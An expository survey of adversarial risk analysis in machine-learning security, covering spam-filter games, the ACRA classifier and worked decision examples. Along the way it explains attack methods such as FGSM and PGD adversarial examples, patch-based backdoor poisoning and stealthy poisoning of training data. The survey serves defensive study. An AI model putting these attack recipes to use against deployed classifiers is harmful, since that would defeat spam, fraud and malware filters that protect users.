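# Adversarial risk analysis in machine-learning security: the published applications and their results

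## Attacks on machine-learning models and the decision theory used against them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people make learning systems fail by altering their data, and of how to build systems that withstand such attacks. Spammers, fraudsters and malware writers, for example, profit when a model makes certain mistakes. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is one approach to the defence. It is used to advise one party to a conflict, who treats the opponent's next move as uncertain and forecasts it by modelling the decision the opponent faces. Since 2018, a small group of statisticians centred on the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Madrid has applied ARA to classifiers and learning agents.

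The defender is the party who runs the model and for whom the analysis is done. The attacker alters data to gain from the model's errors. In this literature, the defender is usually "she" and the attacker "he".

### From a probability to a label

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) follows the textbooks in splitting this job into two stages. The inference stage estimates p(y|x), the probability that an input with features x, such as the words in an email, has true class y. The decision stage then picks the label with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the label's payoffs under each true class, weighted by the probability of that class.

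One set of payoffs from the experiments shows why the second stage matters. A correct label has utility 1, letting a spam email through has utility −1, and blocking a legitimate email has utility −5. If p(spam|x) = 0.7 for an email, the label "spam" has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8, and the label "legitimate" has 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4. The filter should therefore deliver the email even though it is probably spam. With these payoffs, "spam" is the better label only when its probability exceeds 0.75. This threshold falls to 0.5 if both errors have the same utility, and rises to about 0.85 if blocking a legitimate email has utility −10.

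A defender who is more averse to false alarms sets a higher threshold, so an attacker has to change less. A spammer whose email scores 0.9 has to bring the score below 0.75 to get past this filter, but would have to bring it below 0.5 if the defender considered false alarms and missed spam equally bad.

### Where the probability comes from

A discriminative classifier models p(y|x) directly, or learns only the boundary between the classes. Most predictive models in use are of this kind, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology; their examples include logistic regression and the convolutional networks that process images. A generative classifier takes a longer route. It estimates how common each class is, p(y), and what inputs of each class look like, p(x|y), and combines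 the two by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y*ᵢ*) p(y*ᵢ*), where the sum runs over all classes.

The hard part is estimating p(x|y). If the features record the presence or absence of 54 words, there are 2⁵⁴ possible emails, about 18 quadrillion, which is too many to estimate their frequencies by counting. Naive Bayes, the standard generative method for spam detection, assumes that words occur independently within each class, so it needs only 54 word frequencies per class. Words in real language are not independent, but the method often works anyway.

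Generative classifiers have traditionally been less accurate than discriminative ones on high-dimensional data such as photographs. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) gave evidence, from handwritten digits and small natural images, that they resist many attacks of that period better, but did not claim that they would resist every attack. They also suit ARA because a defender who suspects that someone has altered an input wants to know how probable each possible original was, and p(x|y) provides this information.

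Either kind of model has parameters θ, which the defender has to learn from data D. In Bayesian statistics, she expresses her beliefs about θ as probability distributions. The prior p(θ) is her belief before seeing the data. The posterior p(θ|D) is her updated belief. It is proportional to p(D|θ) p(θ), so for a given prior probability it is higher for parameter values that make the data more likely. For example, suppose θ is the rate at which spam contains a certain word, and the prior is uniform from 0 to 1. If 3 of 8 spam emails contain the word, the posterior mean is 0.4.

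Predictions should reflect what remains uncertain about θ. The predictive distribution does this by averaging over the posterior:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ.

In the word example, the predictive probability that the next spam email contains the word is 0.4. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) uses this predictive distribution in the decision stage, where the defender chooses the label that maximises expected utility under p(y|x, D).

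For most models, analysts can't compute the integral exactly, so they estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation. They draw many values of θ from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, compute p(y|x, θ) for each, and take the mean. The probability of any event is roughly the share of simulated cases in which it happens. The attacks in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) use the same method, so they need only samples from the predictive distribution, not a formula for it. The error of such an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of independent draws. With a thousand draws, an estimate of a probability of 0.3 is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points, and reducing that error tenfold requires a hundred times as many draws.

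### What an attacker changes

All of this assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that training inputs and later inputs come from the same distribution and no observation influences another. An attacker breaks this assumption. Both Naveiro and colleagues and Rios Insua and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction tends to trigger detection and switch to many small ones. Ordinary drift, such as rising prices or changing slang, also breaks the assumption, but the fraudsters deliberately choose their change because the model handles it badly.

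Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of all mail is spam, and a friendly phrase appears in 10% of legitimate emails and 1% of spam. By Bayes' rule, an email with the phrase is spam with probability 0.004/0.064, about 6%. If spammers then start putting the phrase in half of their messages, the correct probability rises to 0.20/0.26, or 77%, which is above the threshold of 0.75 in the earlier example. A filter that learned from the old mail still computes 6% and delivers the message, because its estimate of p(x|spam) is still the 1% from before the spammers changed their messages.

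Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks first by timing. An evasion attack changes an input after the defender has trained the model, as the spammers did. A poisoning attack changes the data the model learns from.

They then classify attacks by the attacker's aim. An integrity violation changes particular predictions to ones the attacker wants, an availability violation raises the overall error rate until the system is useless, and a privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data. Poisoning can serve either of the first two aims. In one early attack on spam filters, which they trace to 2008, the attackers sent spam containing long runs of words from normal correspondence. Filters that trained on it began blocking legitimate mail, which is an availability violation. In a backdoor attack, which is an integrity violation, the attacker adds a small patch to some training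 images and gives them a label of his choosing. The trained model then assigns that label to any image with the patch. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) add in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that a defender who notices poisoning of any kind may discard the training set, so the attacker often does better with many slightly altered points than with a few extreme ones.

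The terms for these attacks have changed over the years. Naveiro and colleagues (2018) use "exploratory attack" for what is now called an evasion attack, while Rios Insua and colleagues (2020) use it for a privacy attack. Naveiro and colleagues also use "integrity violation" only for attacks that disguise malicious inputs and leave innocent ones unchanged.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between these, as when the attacker has the training data but not the model. Rios Insua and colleagues consider perfect knowledge almost never realistic, except perhaps for insiders. Vassilev and colleagues agree that the assumption is very strong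 but defend it as a way to test against the worst case. Secrecy gives only limited protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it, and try the results on the real target.

### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

Most research on evasion concerns neural networks and images, where an attacker can use calculus. Training a network means lowering its loss L(θ, x, y), a number that measures how badly its output fits the true label, by adjusting the parameters θ. The attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts the input x so as to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

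x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" first shows why this works on a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its n inputs. If the weights have average size m, the attack shifts the sum by εmn. This shift can be large even when ε is small, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. The paper argues that neural networks are close enough to linear to have the same weakness. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one of the networks it tested misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images.

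Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and takes a fresh gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that returns the image to the permitted set whenever a step takes it outside. That set is usually all images within ε of the original at every pixel. For several test images they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points, and the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured from this that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD. Even if the conjecture holds, there may be rare, worse inputs that gradients do not find.

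Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average, over the data, of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where δ ranges over the permitted changes S.

The defender takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on each against the current parameters, updates the parameters on the attacked copies with their correct labels, and repeats. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a model by weighting the losses on clean and FGSM-attacked images equally, which cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, so the benefit came from the direction of the changes. Using PGD, Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy on digits against their strongest attacks, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

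Defences have improved since then but remain incomplete. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four high-performing, adversarially trained image classifiers on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The best classifier labelled 79.7% of the clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 62.3% under AutoAttack, with changes of at most 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel. It therefore lost more than a fifth of the images it had labelled correctly, even though it had been trained against this kind of attack. The weakest classifier's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 42.2%. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four methods, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists as two variants of PGD, a boundary-seeking attack called FAB, and Square Attack.

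The formula gives no guarantee outside the permitted set. Reznik and colleagues also used an image generator to make pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust models, not used to make the pictures, matched a participant's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time.

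The attacker in the formula wants to raise the defender's loss. He can make any change inside S without penalty but none outside it, and he always finds the one that is worst for the defender. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, object that this leaves out the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's strategy. Real attackers can behave quite differently. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing gradients. To anticipate such attackers, a defender needs some account of what they want, what they know and how much effort or money each alteration takes.

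## From games with shared knowledge to forecasting an attacker, 1982 to 2017

Game theory is one such account. A game lists the players, the actions open to each, and what every combination of actions is worth to each player. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own action. The players can reason their way to an equilibrium if they have common knowledge: each knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. A spammer and a mail provider are unlikely to have common knowledge, because each has good reason to hide its aims and beliefs from the other.

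### The spam filter and the spammer take turns

Rios Insua and colleagues trace most game-theoretic work on attacks against learning systems to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004). In its game, the defender gains or loses depending on whether she labels messages correctly. The attacker gains when spam passes as legitimate mail and loses something for each feature he changes. He can alter only his own messages.

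An equilibrium of this game would be a classifier and a rule for disguising spam, each the best reply to the other. Finding one is generally infeasible because there are too many possible classifiers. With five yes-or-no features, there are 32 possible messages but more than four billion ways to sort them into two classes. Dalvi and colleagues also thought it highly unrealistic to expect a real opponent to play optimally, so they had the two sides take turns.

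The defender moves first and trains a naive Bayes filter on clean data, as if nobody would attack it. For each message x, the filter computes the log odds, the logarithm of p(spam|x)/p(legitimate|x), and blocks the message if they exceed a threshold set by the defender's utilities. The log odds are a sum with one term per word, so adding a given word always shifts the total by the same amount.

The attacker knows this filter completely. For each blocked message, he looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the log odds down to the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth to him. Suppose, as an invented example, that a message is 1.5 above the threshold, and he can add three words that lower its log odds by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, at a cost of 1 each. No two words are enough, so he needs all three, at a total cost of 3. If delivery is worth 20 to him, as it was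 in the experiments, he adds them.

The defender can work out the attacker's rule too, and in her reply she corrects a single term of Bayes' rule. Legitimate mail looks the same as before, and so does the share of spam in the total. What has changed is how often spam looks like the observed message x':

p_A(x'|spam) = Σ p(x|spam), where the sum runs over every x that the attacker would send as x'.

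Suppose a message has probability 0.001 among legitimate mail and 0.0001 among undisguised spam. The original filter treats it as ten times more typical of legitimate mail. If the attacker would disguise other spam messages, with a combined probability of 0.002, to look like this one, its corrected probability among spam is 0.0021, about twice its probability among legitimate mail. The correction can also clear legitimate mail that looks like undisguised spam. Such a message becomes less suspicious because a spammer would probably have disguised it.

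Dalvi and colleagues tested the filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages when there was no attack. When the attacker could add up to 20 words, naive Bayes missed all 481, while the corrected filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the attacker could only replace words with synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 and the corrected filter missed 164. The simulated attacker had exactly the costs, payoffs and rule that the corrected filter assumed, so the test didn't measure how much the correction helps when those assumptions are wrong.

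The game assumes a great deal about who knows what:

- Both sides know all of each other's costs and payoffs.
- The attacker knows the trained filter, including every word probability in it.
- He thinks that the defender is unaware of him.
- The defender knows that he thinks this, and that he will make his best reply to the original filter. She also takes her training data to be clean.

Dalvi and colleagues admitted the players were unlikely to know each other's parameters in practice, but thought each could roughly guess them. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied attackers who have to learn about it by sending it queries.

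Dalvi and colleagues also repeated the game, training a new naive Bayes model after each round for the attacker to target. The game never settled, and the filter's average utility alternated between two values. Once spammers had added innocent words to their messages, a filter trained on those messages stopped treating the words as innocent. The spammers then dropped the words, so the next filter treated them as innocent again.

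### Committing to a model that the attacker will see

A defender who expects the attacker to study her filter can take this into account before she releases it. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower sees it before choosing his own. The leader here is the learner, who picks the parameters w of a predictive model. The follower then changes the data:

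choose w to minimise C_D(w, D'), where D' is the data set that minimises C_A(w, D').

C_D is the learner's prediction loss plus a penalty for complicated models. C_A is the follower's loss plus a penalty that grows with the squared distance he moves each data point. If several replies are equally good for him, the learner plans for the one that is worst for her.

Adversarial training also has two layers, but its attacker aims only to maximise the defender's loss. Brückner and Scheffer gave the follower its own aims because a fraudster's profit is not the exact opposite of a mail provider's filtering goals, which can make a worst-case defence too pessimistic. Their follower also includes senders of legitimate mail, who want their messages delivered too.

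The follower in this game needs to know w, but not the learner's costs. The learner has to know the follower's cost function exactly, including the penalty for moving data, and to assume that he minimises it. The version in which both sides move at once requires more, because a Nash equilibrium is guaranteed to be a good choice for the learner only if the game has just one, the adversary plays it too, and he has no information about her model.

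Such nested problems are hard to solve even when every part is linear. Brückner and Scheffer made theirs manageable by assuming that the follower has a smooth convex loss and can move the data anywhere in the feature space. Each message then has a single best altered version, which the learner can write into her own optimisation.

They tested the result on real mail, with no simulated attacker. In each of four collections, they trained models on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000, then tested them on later mail. One version of the Stackelberg model was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Against the Nash model, the counts were 16 and 14. In the one collection that covered only a few months, most methods did about equally well. This is consistent with the advantage coming from handling change over time,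 but the test can't separate spammers' reactions from ordinary drift in what people write.

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, dropped the assumption that the learner knows the adversary's aims exactly. Their learner predicts a number rather than a class, and has a prior over the parameters of the adversary's objective. This makes the problem a Bayesian game, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. Each player has a private "type" that determines their payoffs and beliefs, and in equilibrium each player, whatever their type, plays a best reply to the other's strategy. Großhans and colleagues gave conditions under which exactly one equilibrium exists. According to Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, researchers had until then established existence and uniqueness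 only for quadratic costs.

A Bayesian game still requires common knowledge of the prior over types. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that in Harsanyi's solution, both players share this prior and each knows that the other has it. The spammer no longer has to reveal his costs, but he is assumed to know what the mail provider believes about them.

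### A probability for the opponent's move

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, and separately the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, had proposed instead that a player should treat the opponent's choice like any other uncertain event. She assigns a probability to each action he might take, then picks the action that gives her the highest expected utility. Kadane and Larkey thought that game theorists, in their search for "solution concepts", often lost the distinction between how people should play and how they do play. To choose well, a player needs to forecast what her opponent will do, even if it isn't what he should do.

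Banks and colleagues call these early proposals non-constructive because they gave no method for arriving at the probabilities. David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks supplied one in their 2009 paper "Adversarial risk analysis". Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, describe adversarial risk analysis (ARA) as a response to two shortcomings: game theory assumes common knowledge, and conventional risk analysis cannot represent an opponent who thinks strategically.

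In the simplest case, the defender chooses a defence d, the attacker sees it and chooses an action a, and an outcome s follows. The defender knows her own utility u_D(d, a, s), and can assess p_D(s|d, a), the probability of each outcome, by ordinary risk analysis. What she lacks is p_D(a|d), the probability that the attacker responds to d with a. ARA builds it as follows:

1. She expresses her uncertainty about the attacker's utilities, and about his beliefs concerning the outcome, as probability distributions.
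2. For a given d, she draws one set of utilities and one set of beliefs from these distributions, and finds the action that maximises the expected utility of an attacker who has them.
3. She repeats the draw many times. The share of draws in which a comes out best is her forecast p_D(a|d).
4. She computes her own expected utility for d, which is Σₐ Σₛ u_D(d, a, s) p_D(s|d, a) p_D(a|d).
5. She does this for every available defence and chooses the one with the highest result.

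The best action found in step 2 varies from draw to draw, so the defender treats it as a random quantity, called the random optimal attack. The attacker's choice in step 2 depends on his own estimate of his chance of success, but the defender's expected utility in step 4 depends on her estimate of that chance.

Step 2 can also use a different model of the attacker. Banks and colleagues mention prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. They also suggest mixing models of several kinds of attacker if the defender doesn't know which kind she faces.

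The first applications of ARA were outside machine learning. Between 2011 and 2016, analysts used it to route convoys through networks where an enemy might ambush them, advise a ship's owner on piracy, plan against terrorism and allocate security resources in cities. ACRA, a method for two-class problems such as spam detection, first applied ARA to classifiers in 2018.

### A worked example

Suppose a successful attack costs the defender 100. She can buy an upgrade for 20 that cuts an attack's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.4, and the attacker will see whether she has bought it. Attacking costs him 3, and he gains G if he succeeds. She doesn't know G, so she gives it a uniform distribution from 0 to 10.

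He attacks if his expected gain is greater than his cost. Without the upgrade, this means 0.9G > 3, or G above 3.33, which has probability 0.67. With the upgrade, it means 0.4G > 3, or G above 7.5, which has probability 0.25. If she simulated the problem with 1,000 draws of G, he would attack the old system in about 667 of them and the new one in about 250.

Her expected loss is therefore 0.67 × 0.9 × 100 = 60 without the upgrade, and 20 + 0.25 × 0.4 × 100 = 30 with it. The table compares this with an analysis that treats G as known to be 5, the mean of her distribution.

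| Defence | Attack probability, G uncertain | Expected loss | Attack probability, G = 5 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | 0.67 | 60 | 1 | 90 |
| Upgrade | 0.25 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

With G = 5, an attack on the upgraded system would bring the attacker 2 on average and cost him 3, so the analysis predicts that the upgrade is certain to deter him. The upgrade is worth buying at a price of 20 under both analyses, but the highest price worth paying is 50 under the forecast and 90 with G = 5. At a price of 60, a defender would buy it if he took G = 5 as a fact, but not if he used the forecast.

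The analysis with a known G is also sensitive to errors in G. If the true value is 8, the attacker is not deterred, and the defender's expected loss after the upgrade is 60 instead of 20. Widening the uniform distribution to run from 0 to 11 raises the forecast loss only from 30 to about 33. Banks and colleagues similarly report that, in published examples, ARA solutions tended to be more robust than Nash equilibria calculated from point estimates of the attacker's judgements. A forecast can still be badly wrong if the distribution it uses is badly wrong.

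The defender may also be uncertain about the attacker's beliefs. Suppose there is an even chance that he doesn't realise what the upgrade does and still thinks he would succeed with probability 0.9. The probability of an attack on the upgraded system is then the average of 0.67 and 0.25, or 0.46. Her expected loss rises from 30 to 38, given that his attacks actually succeed only 40% of the time.

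### Beliefs about beliefs

The example is easy because the attacker sees what the defender has done. If he can't see it, he has to guess, and she has to forecast his guess. Let p be his probability that she bought the upgrade. He then expects to succeed with probability 0.9 − 0.5p.

If the attacker is sure that the defender hasn't bought the upgrade, he attacks with probability 0.67. Buying it would then reduce her expected loss from 60 to 47. If he follows this reasoning, he expects her to buy the upgrade and attacks with probability only 0.25. She should then save the money, because her expected loss is 22.5 without the upgrade and 30 with it. If he foresees this too, he again expects no upgrade, so she should buy it, and her best choice keeps alternating with each further step of reasoning.

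One way to stop the regress is to decide how far the opponent reasons. In level-k thinking, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed in the 1990s, a level-0 player doesn't reason about the opponent, a level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, and so on. Dalvi and colleagues' game fits this description, with naive Bayes at level 0, the spammer at level 1 and the corrected filter at level 2. According to Banks and colleagues, studies have found that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. These findings are useful, but they may underestimate an organised attacker who has weeks to plan and can test ideas against the real system.

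A defender who doesn't know how far the attacker reasons can put a prior on the attacker's level of reasoning and update it, as Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues (2026) do in *Adversarial Graph Traversal*. In their simulations, a convoy crosses a grid of roads and collects a payoff at each junction, while an opponent reduces the payoff at one neighbouring junction by 30%. A level-0 opponent reduces the highest payoff, while a level-1 opponent expects the convoy to avoid that junction, so he usually reduces the second highest. The convoy's commander starts with a uniform prior on the probability that her opponent is at level 0, and revises it after seeing the payoff at each junction.

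Banks, Gallego and colleagues find it more natural to continue the recursion for as long as the defender has real information, and then to use a non-informative distribution, one that adds as little information as possible. If she knows nothing about p in the upgrade example, she can treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The attack probability then averages 0.51, and the upgrade is the better choice, at 41 against 46.

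With mirror equilibrium, the defender does not have to choose a level. She assumes that the attacker analyses her in the same way as she analyses him, and looks for a consistent pair of forecasts. Suppose she thinks that he puts the price of the upgrade at 30. In the only consistent pair, he expects her to upgrade with probability 0.3 and she expects him to attack with probability 0.6, because at that attack probability a defender facing a price of 30 would have an expected loss of 54 whether or not she bought the upgrade. The defender keeps 0.6 as her forecast but uses her real price of 20 to make the decision. Her expected loss is 44 with the upgrade and 54 without it, so she buys it.

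Each of these ways of stopping adds an assumption about the attacker's reasoning, and in this example the choice of level alone can reverse the decision. Defenders who move first and in the open don't have this problem, because the attacker can see what they did.

### The dispute with game theorists

Harsanyi answered Kadane and Larkey in the same issue of the journal. In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), he argued that rejecting game theory's solution concepts ignores the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational.

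The hidden upgrade example illustrates the value of this information. Suppose both sides know the price of 20, the loss of 100 and the distribution of G, and each expects the other to reason correctly. Only one pair of beliefs is consistent with these assumptions. The attacker gives the upgrade a probability of 0.8, and the defender gives an attack a probability of 0.4. Both of her options then have an expected cost of 36, and neither side would gain by reasoning further. A defender who instead uses a level-k forecast assumes that the attacker is wrong about her.

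ARA keeps part of what Harsanyi wanted to keep. In the standard version, the attacker maximises expected utility in every draw, so an action that always gives him less utility than some other action gets a probability of zero. But ARA drops the assumption that his expectations about the defender are correct. This seems reasonable in security, since he usually doesn't know her costs and she has no reason to tell him. Banks and colleagues add that behavioural economists have repeatedly found people departing from what game theory prescribes. Harsanyi did allow that game theory could still be a useful guide where players don't expect complete rationality from each other. An ARA defender can use it this way by giving some probability, say one third, to an opponent who seeks an equilibrium.

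The disagreement matters less when the defender moves first. Banks and colleagues show that ARA and the Bayesian game then recommend the same action, provided they start from the same distributions. In the visible-upgrade example, G is the attacker's type, the uniform distribution is the prior, and the Bayesian game gives the same losses of 60 and 30. The attacker only has to see the defence and know his own interests, so knowing the defender's prior would not change his choice. ARA's numerical advantage here is over games that treat the attacker's payoffs as known, such as those of Dalvi and colleagues and of Brückner and Scheffer. Compared with a Bayesian game, ARA adds a procedure for constructing the prior and the freedom to regard it as the defender's private opinion. ARA and the Bayesian game can recommend different actions when the two sides move at once.

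Constructing these distributions takes work, and published counts of how many are needed differ. Joshi and colleagues calculate that in a simultaneous game with n players, ARA needs n − 1 probability distributions and a Bayesian game needs n(n − 1). With five players, that is 4 against 20. This comparison understates the work ARA requires, because each of the n − 1 forecasts may itself rest on several distributions. Banks and colleagues list the ingredients for two players. Traditional game theory needs four: each side's utilities and each side's probabilities for the outcomes. In a level-1 analysis, the defender needs her own two, plus distributions over the attacker's utilities, his outcome probabilities and his forecast of what she will do. A level-2 analysis replaces that last forecast with three distributions describing how he sees her problem, for a total of seven. They conclude that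 all the methods take significant effort.

Game theorists have meanwhile relaxed some of their own assumptions without turning to probabilities. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) gives the example of a homeowner who understates the distance to the nearest station to get a high valuation from a surveyor's model. The learner commits first and the adversary replies, as in the Stackelberg game of 2011, but the adversary's problem doesn't have to be convex or have a single solution. If the adversary has several best replies, the learner prepares for the one that hurts her most, which is why Benfield and colleagues call the model pessimistic. They also require the altered data to stay similar to the original, because a surveyor would notice an implausible value.

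This pessimism applies only to ties. The learner still has to specify the valuation the homeowner wants and how far he is willing to distort the truth. In the visible-upgrade example, a tie occurs when the attacker is known to have G = 7.5, because he then breaks even on average by attacking the upgraded system. A pessimistic defender assumes he attacks and puts her expected loss after the upgrade at 60. If she knew that G was 7.4, she would put it at 20, because he would not attack.

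## The first classifier built on adversarial risk analysis, 2018 to 2019

Dalvi and colleagues' corrected filter sums over the spam messages that an attacker would disguise as the message it received. It assumes the attacker's costs and payoffs are known, so each possible original is either included or excluded. In 2018, Roi Naveiro, Alberto Redondo, David Ríos Insua and Fabrizio Ruggeri kept the sum but weighted each possible original by the probability that the attacker would disguise it as the received message. They called their method ACRA, and the journal version appeared in 2019.

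### The defender's decision rule

ACRA is for a defender who sorts objects into two classes, malicious (+) and innocent (−). She observes x', which may be an altered version of some other object x. Naveiro and colleagues list what she needs to know before she can choose a label:

- p(+) and p(−), how common each class is.
- p(x|+) and p(x|−), what objects of each class look like when nobody alters them.
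- p(x'|x, a), the chance that attack a turns x into x'.
- u(label, class), her utility for each label under each true class.
- p(a|x, +), the chance that an attacker with the malicious object x chooses attack a.

She can estimate the first two from clean training data with a generative classifier such as naive Bayes. The third is always 0 or 1 because ACRA assumes that a given attack on a given object always has the same result. The utilities are her own, and only the last item requires her to forecast what another person will do.

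She also has to list the originating instances, which are every x that some available attack could turn into x'. The list includes x' itself, since the attacker may not have changed anything. If he can add at most one word to an email, an email containing ten of the filter's dictionary words has eleven possible originals: itself and the ten versions with one of those words missing. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (Ríos Insua, Naveiro and Gallego, 2020) suggests taking every x within a certain distance of x' when the attacks are harder to list.

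As in Dalvi and colleagues' correction, the only term of Bayes' rule that has to change is p(x'|+). The defender adds up all the ways in which a malicious x' could have come about:

p_A(x'|+) = Σₓ Σₐ p(x'|x, a) p(a|x, +) p(x|+).

For each x, the only attack that contributes to this sum is the one that turns x into x'. Writing p(x→x') for the probability that the attacker chooses it gives

p_A(x'|+) = Σₓ p(x→x') p(x|+), where x runs over the originating instances.

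Innocent objects need no correction, because ACRA assumes that nobody alters them. The defender therefore picks the label that maximises

u(label, +) p(+) Σₓ p(x→x') p(x|+) + u(label, −) p(−) p(x'|−).

With only two labels, this reduces to a comparison with a threshold. She labels x' malicious if

Σₓ p(x→x') p(x|+) > t, where t = [u(−, −) − u(+, −)] p(−) p(x'|−) / ([u(+, +) − u(−, +)] p(+)).

The first bracket is her loss from flagging an innocent object, and the second is her loss from missing a malicious one. With the payoffs used earlier (1 for a correct label, −1 for missed spam, −5 for blocked legitimate mail), the brackets are 6 and 2, so she flags an object only if the malicious explanation is more than three times as probable as the innocent one.

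Only the left side of the inequality depends on the attacker. Since no attack probability exceeds 1, the left side is at most the sum of p(x|+) over all the possible originals. If that sum is below t, the object is safe to accept under any forecast, so the defender doesn't need to model the attacker.

If the defender knew the attacker's utilities and beliefs exactly, she could work out his choice for every x, and each p(x→x') would be 0 or 1. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* points out that the rule would then be the same as Dalvi and colleagues' correction.

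### Two words

An invented example with two words, "free" and "meeting", illustrates the rule. Suppose 40% of mail is spam and both kinds of error are equally bad for the defender. In the clean training data, 60% of spam contains only "free" and 10% contains both words, while 15% of legitimate mail contains both. The table shows one way to fill in the remaining probabilities. Each entry is a share of all mail, so the entry for spam containing only "free" is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

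| Words in the email | Legitimate | Spam, undisguised | Spam, after disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free" only | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| both | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.232 |
| "meeting" only | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| neither | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

An email with both words arrives. A filter that ignores the attacker compares 0.04 with 0.09 and delivers it.

Now suppose the defender expects spammers to add "meeting" to 80% of the spam that contains only "free", and to leave their other messages unchanged. If the email is spam, it has three possible originals. Spam that already had both words contributes 0.04. Spam with only "free" contributes 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.192. Spam with only "meeting" contributes nothing, because these spammers never add "free". The total for spam is now 0.232, compared with 0.09 for legitimate email, so the filter blocks the email.

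The defender doesn't need to know the 80% figure precisely. If q is the probability that spammers add the word, the filter blocks the email when 0.04 + 0.24q > 0.09, which is true for any q above about 0.21. Her utilities matter much more here. With the payoff of −5 for blocking legitimate mail, 0.04 + 0.24q would have to exceed 0.27, so the filter would block the email only if q were above 0.96.

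The forecast also affects how the defender should treat mail that contains only "free". If 80% of this spam acquires a second word, the undisguised spam falls to 0.048, below the 0.06 for legitimate mail. The defender should therefore deliver emails that contain only "free", which the unaware filter blocks. This holds once q passes 0.75. The next table shows the share of all mail that the defender labels correctly under each range of forecasts.

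| Forecast q | Mail she blocks | Correct if nobody attacks | Correct if spammers disguise 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.21 | "free" only | 78% | 59% |
| 0.21 to 0.75 | "free" only, and both words | 73% | 73% |
| above 0.75 | both words | 55% | 74% |

Compared with the middle row, a defender who is sure of an attack is one percentage point more accurate if she is right and 18 points less accurate if she is wrong. A defender with a forecast in the middle range blocks the spam whether or not the spammers have added the extra word, so her accuracy doesn't depend on what they do. But she also blocks more legitimate mail, amounting to 15% of all mail instead of 6% or 9%.

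### What the attacker wants

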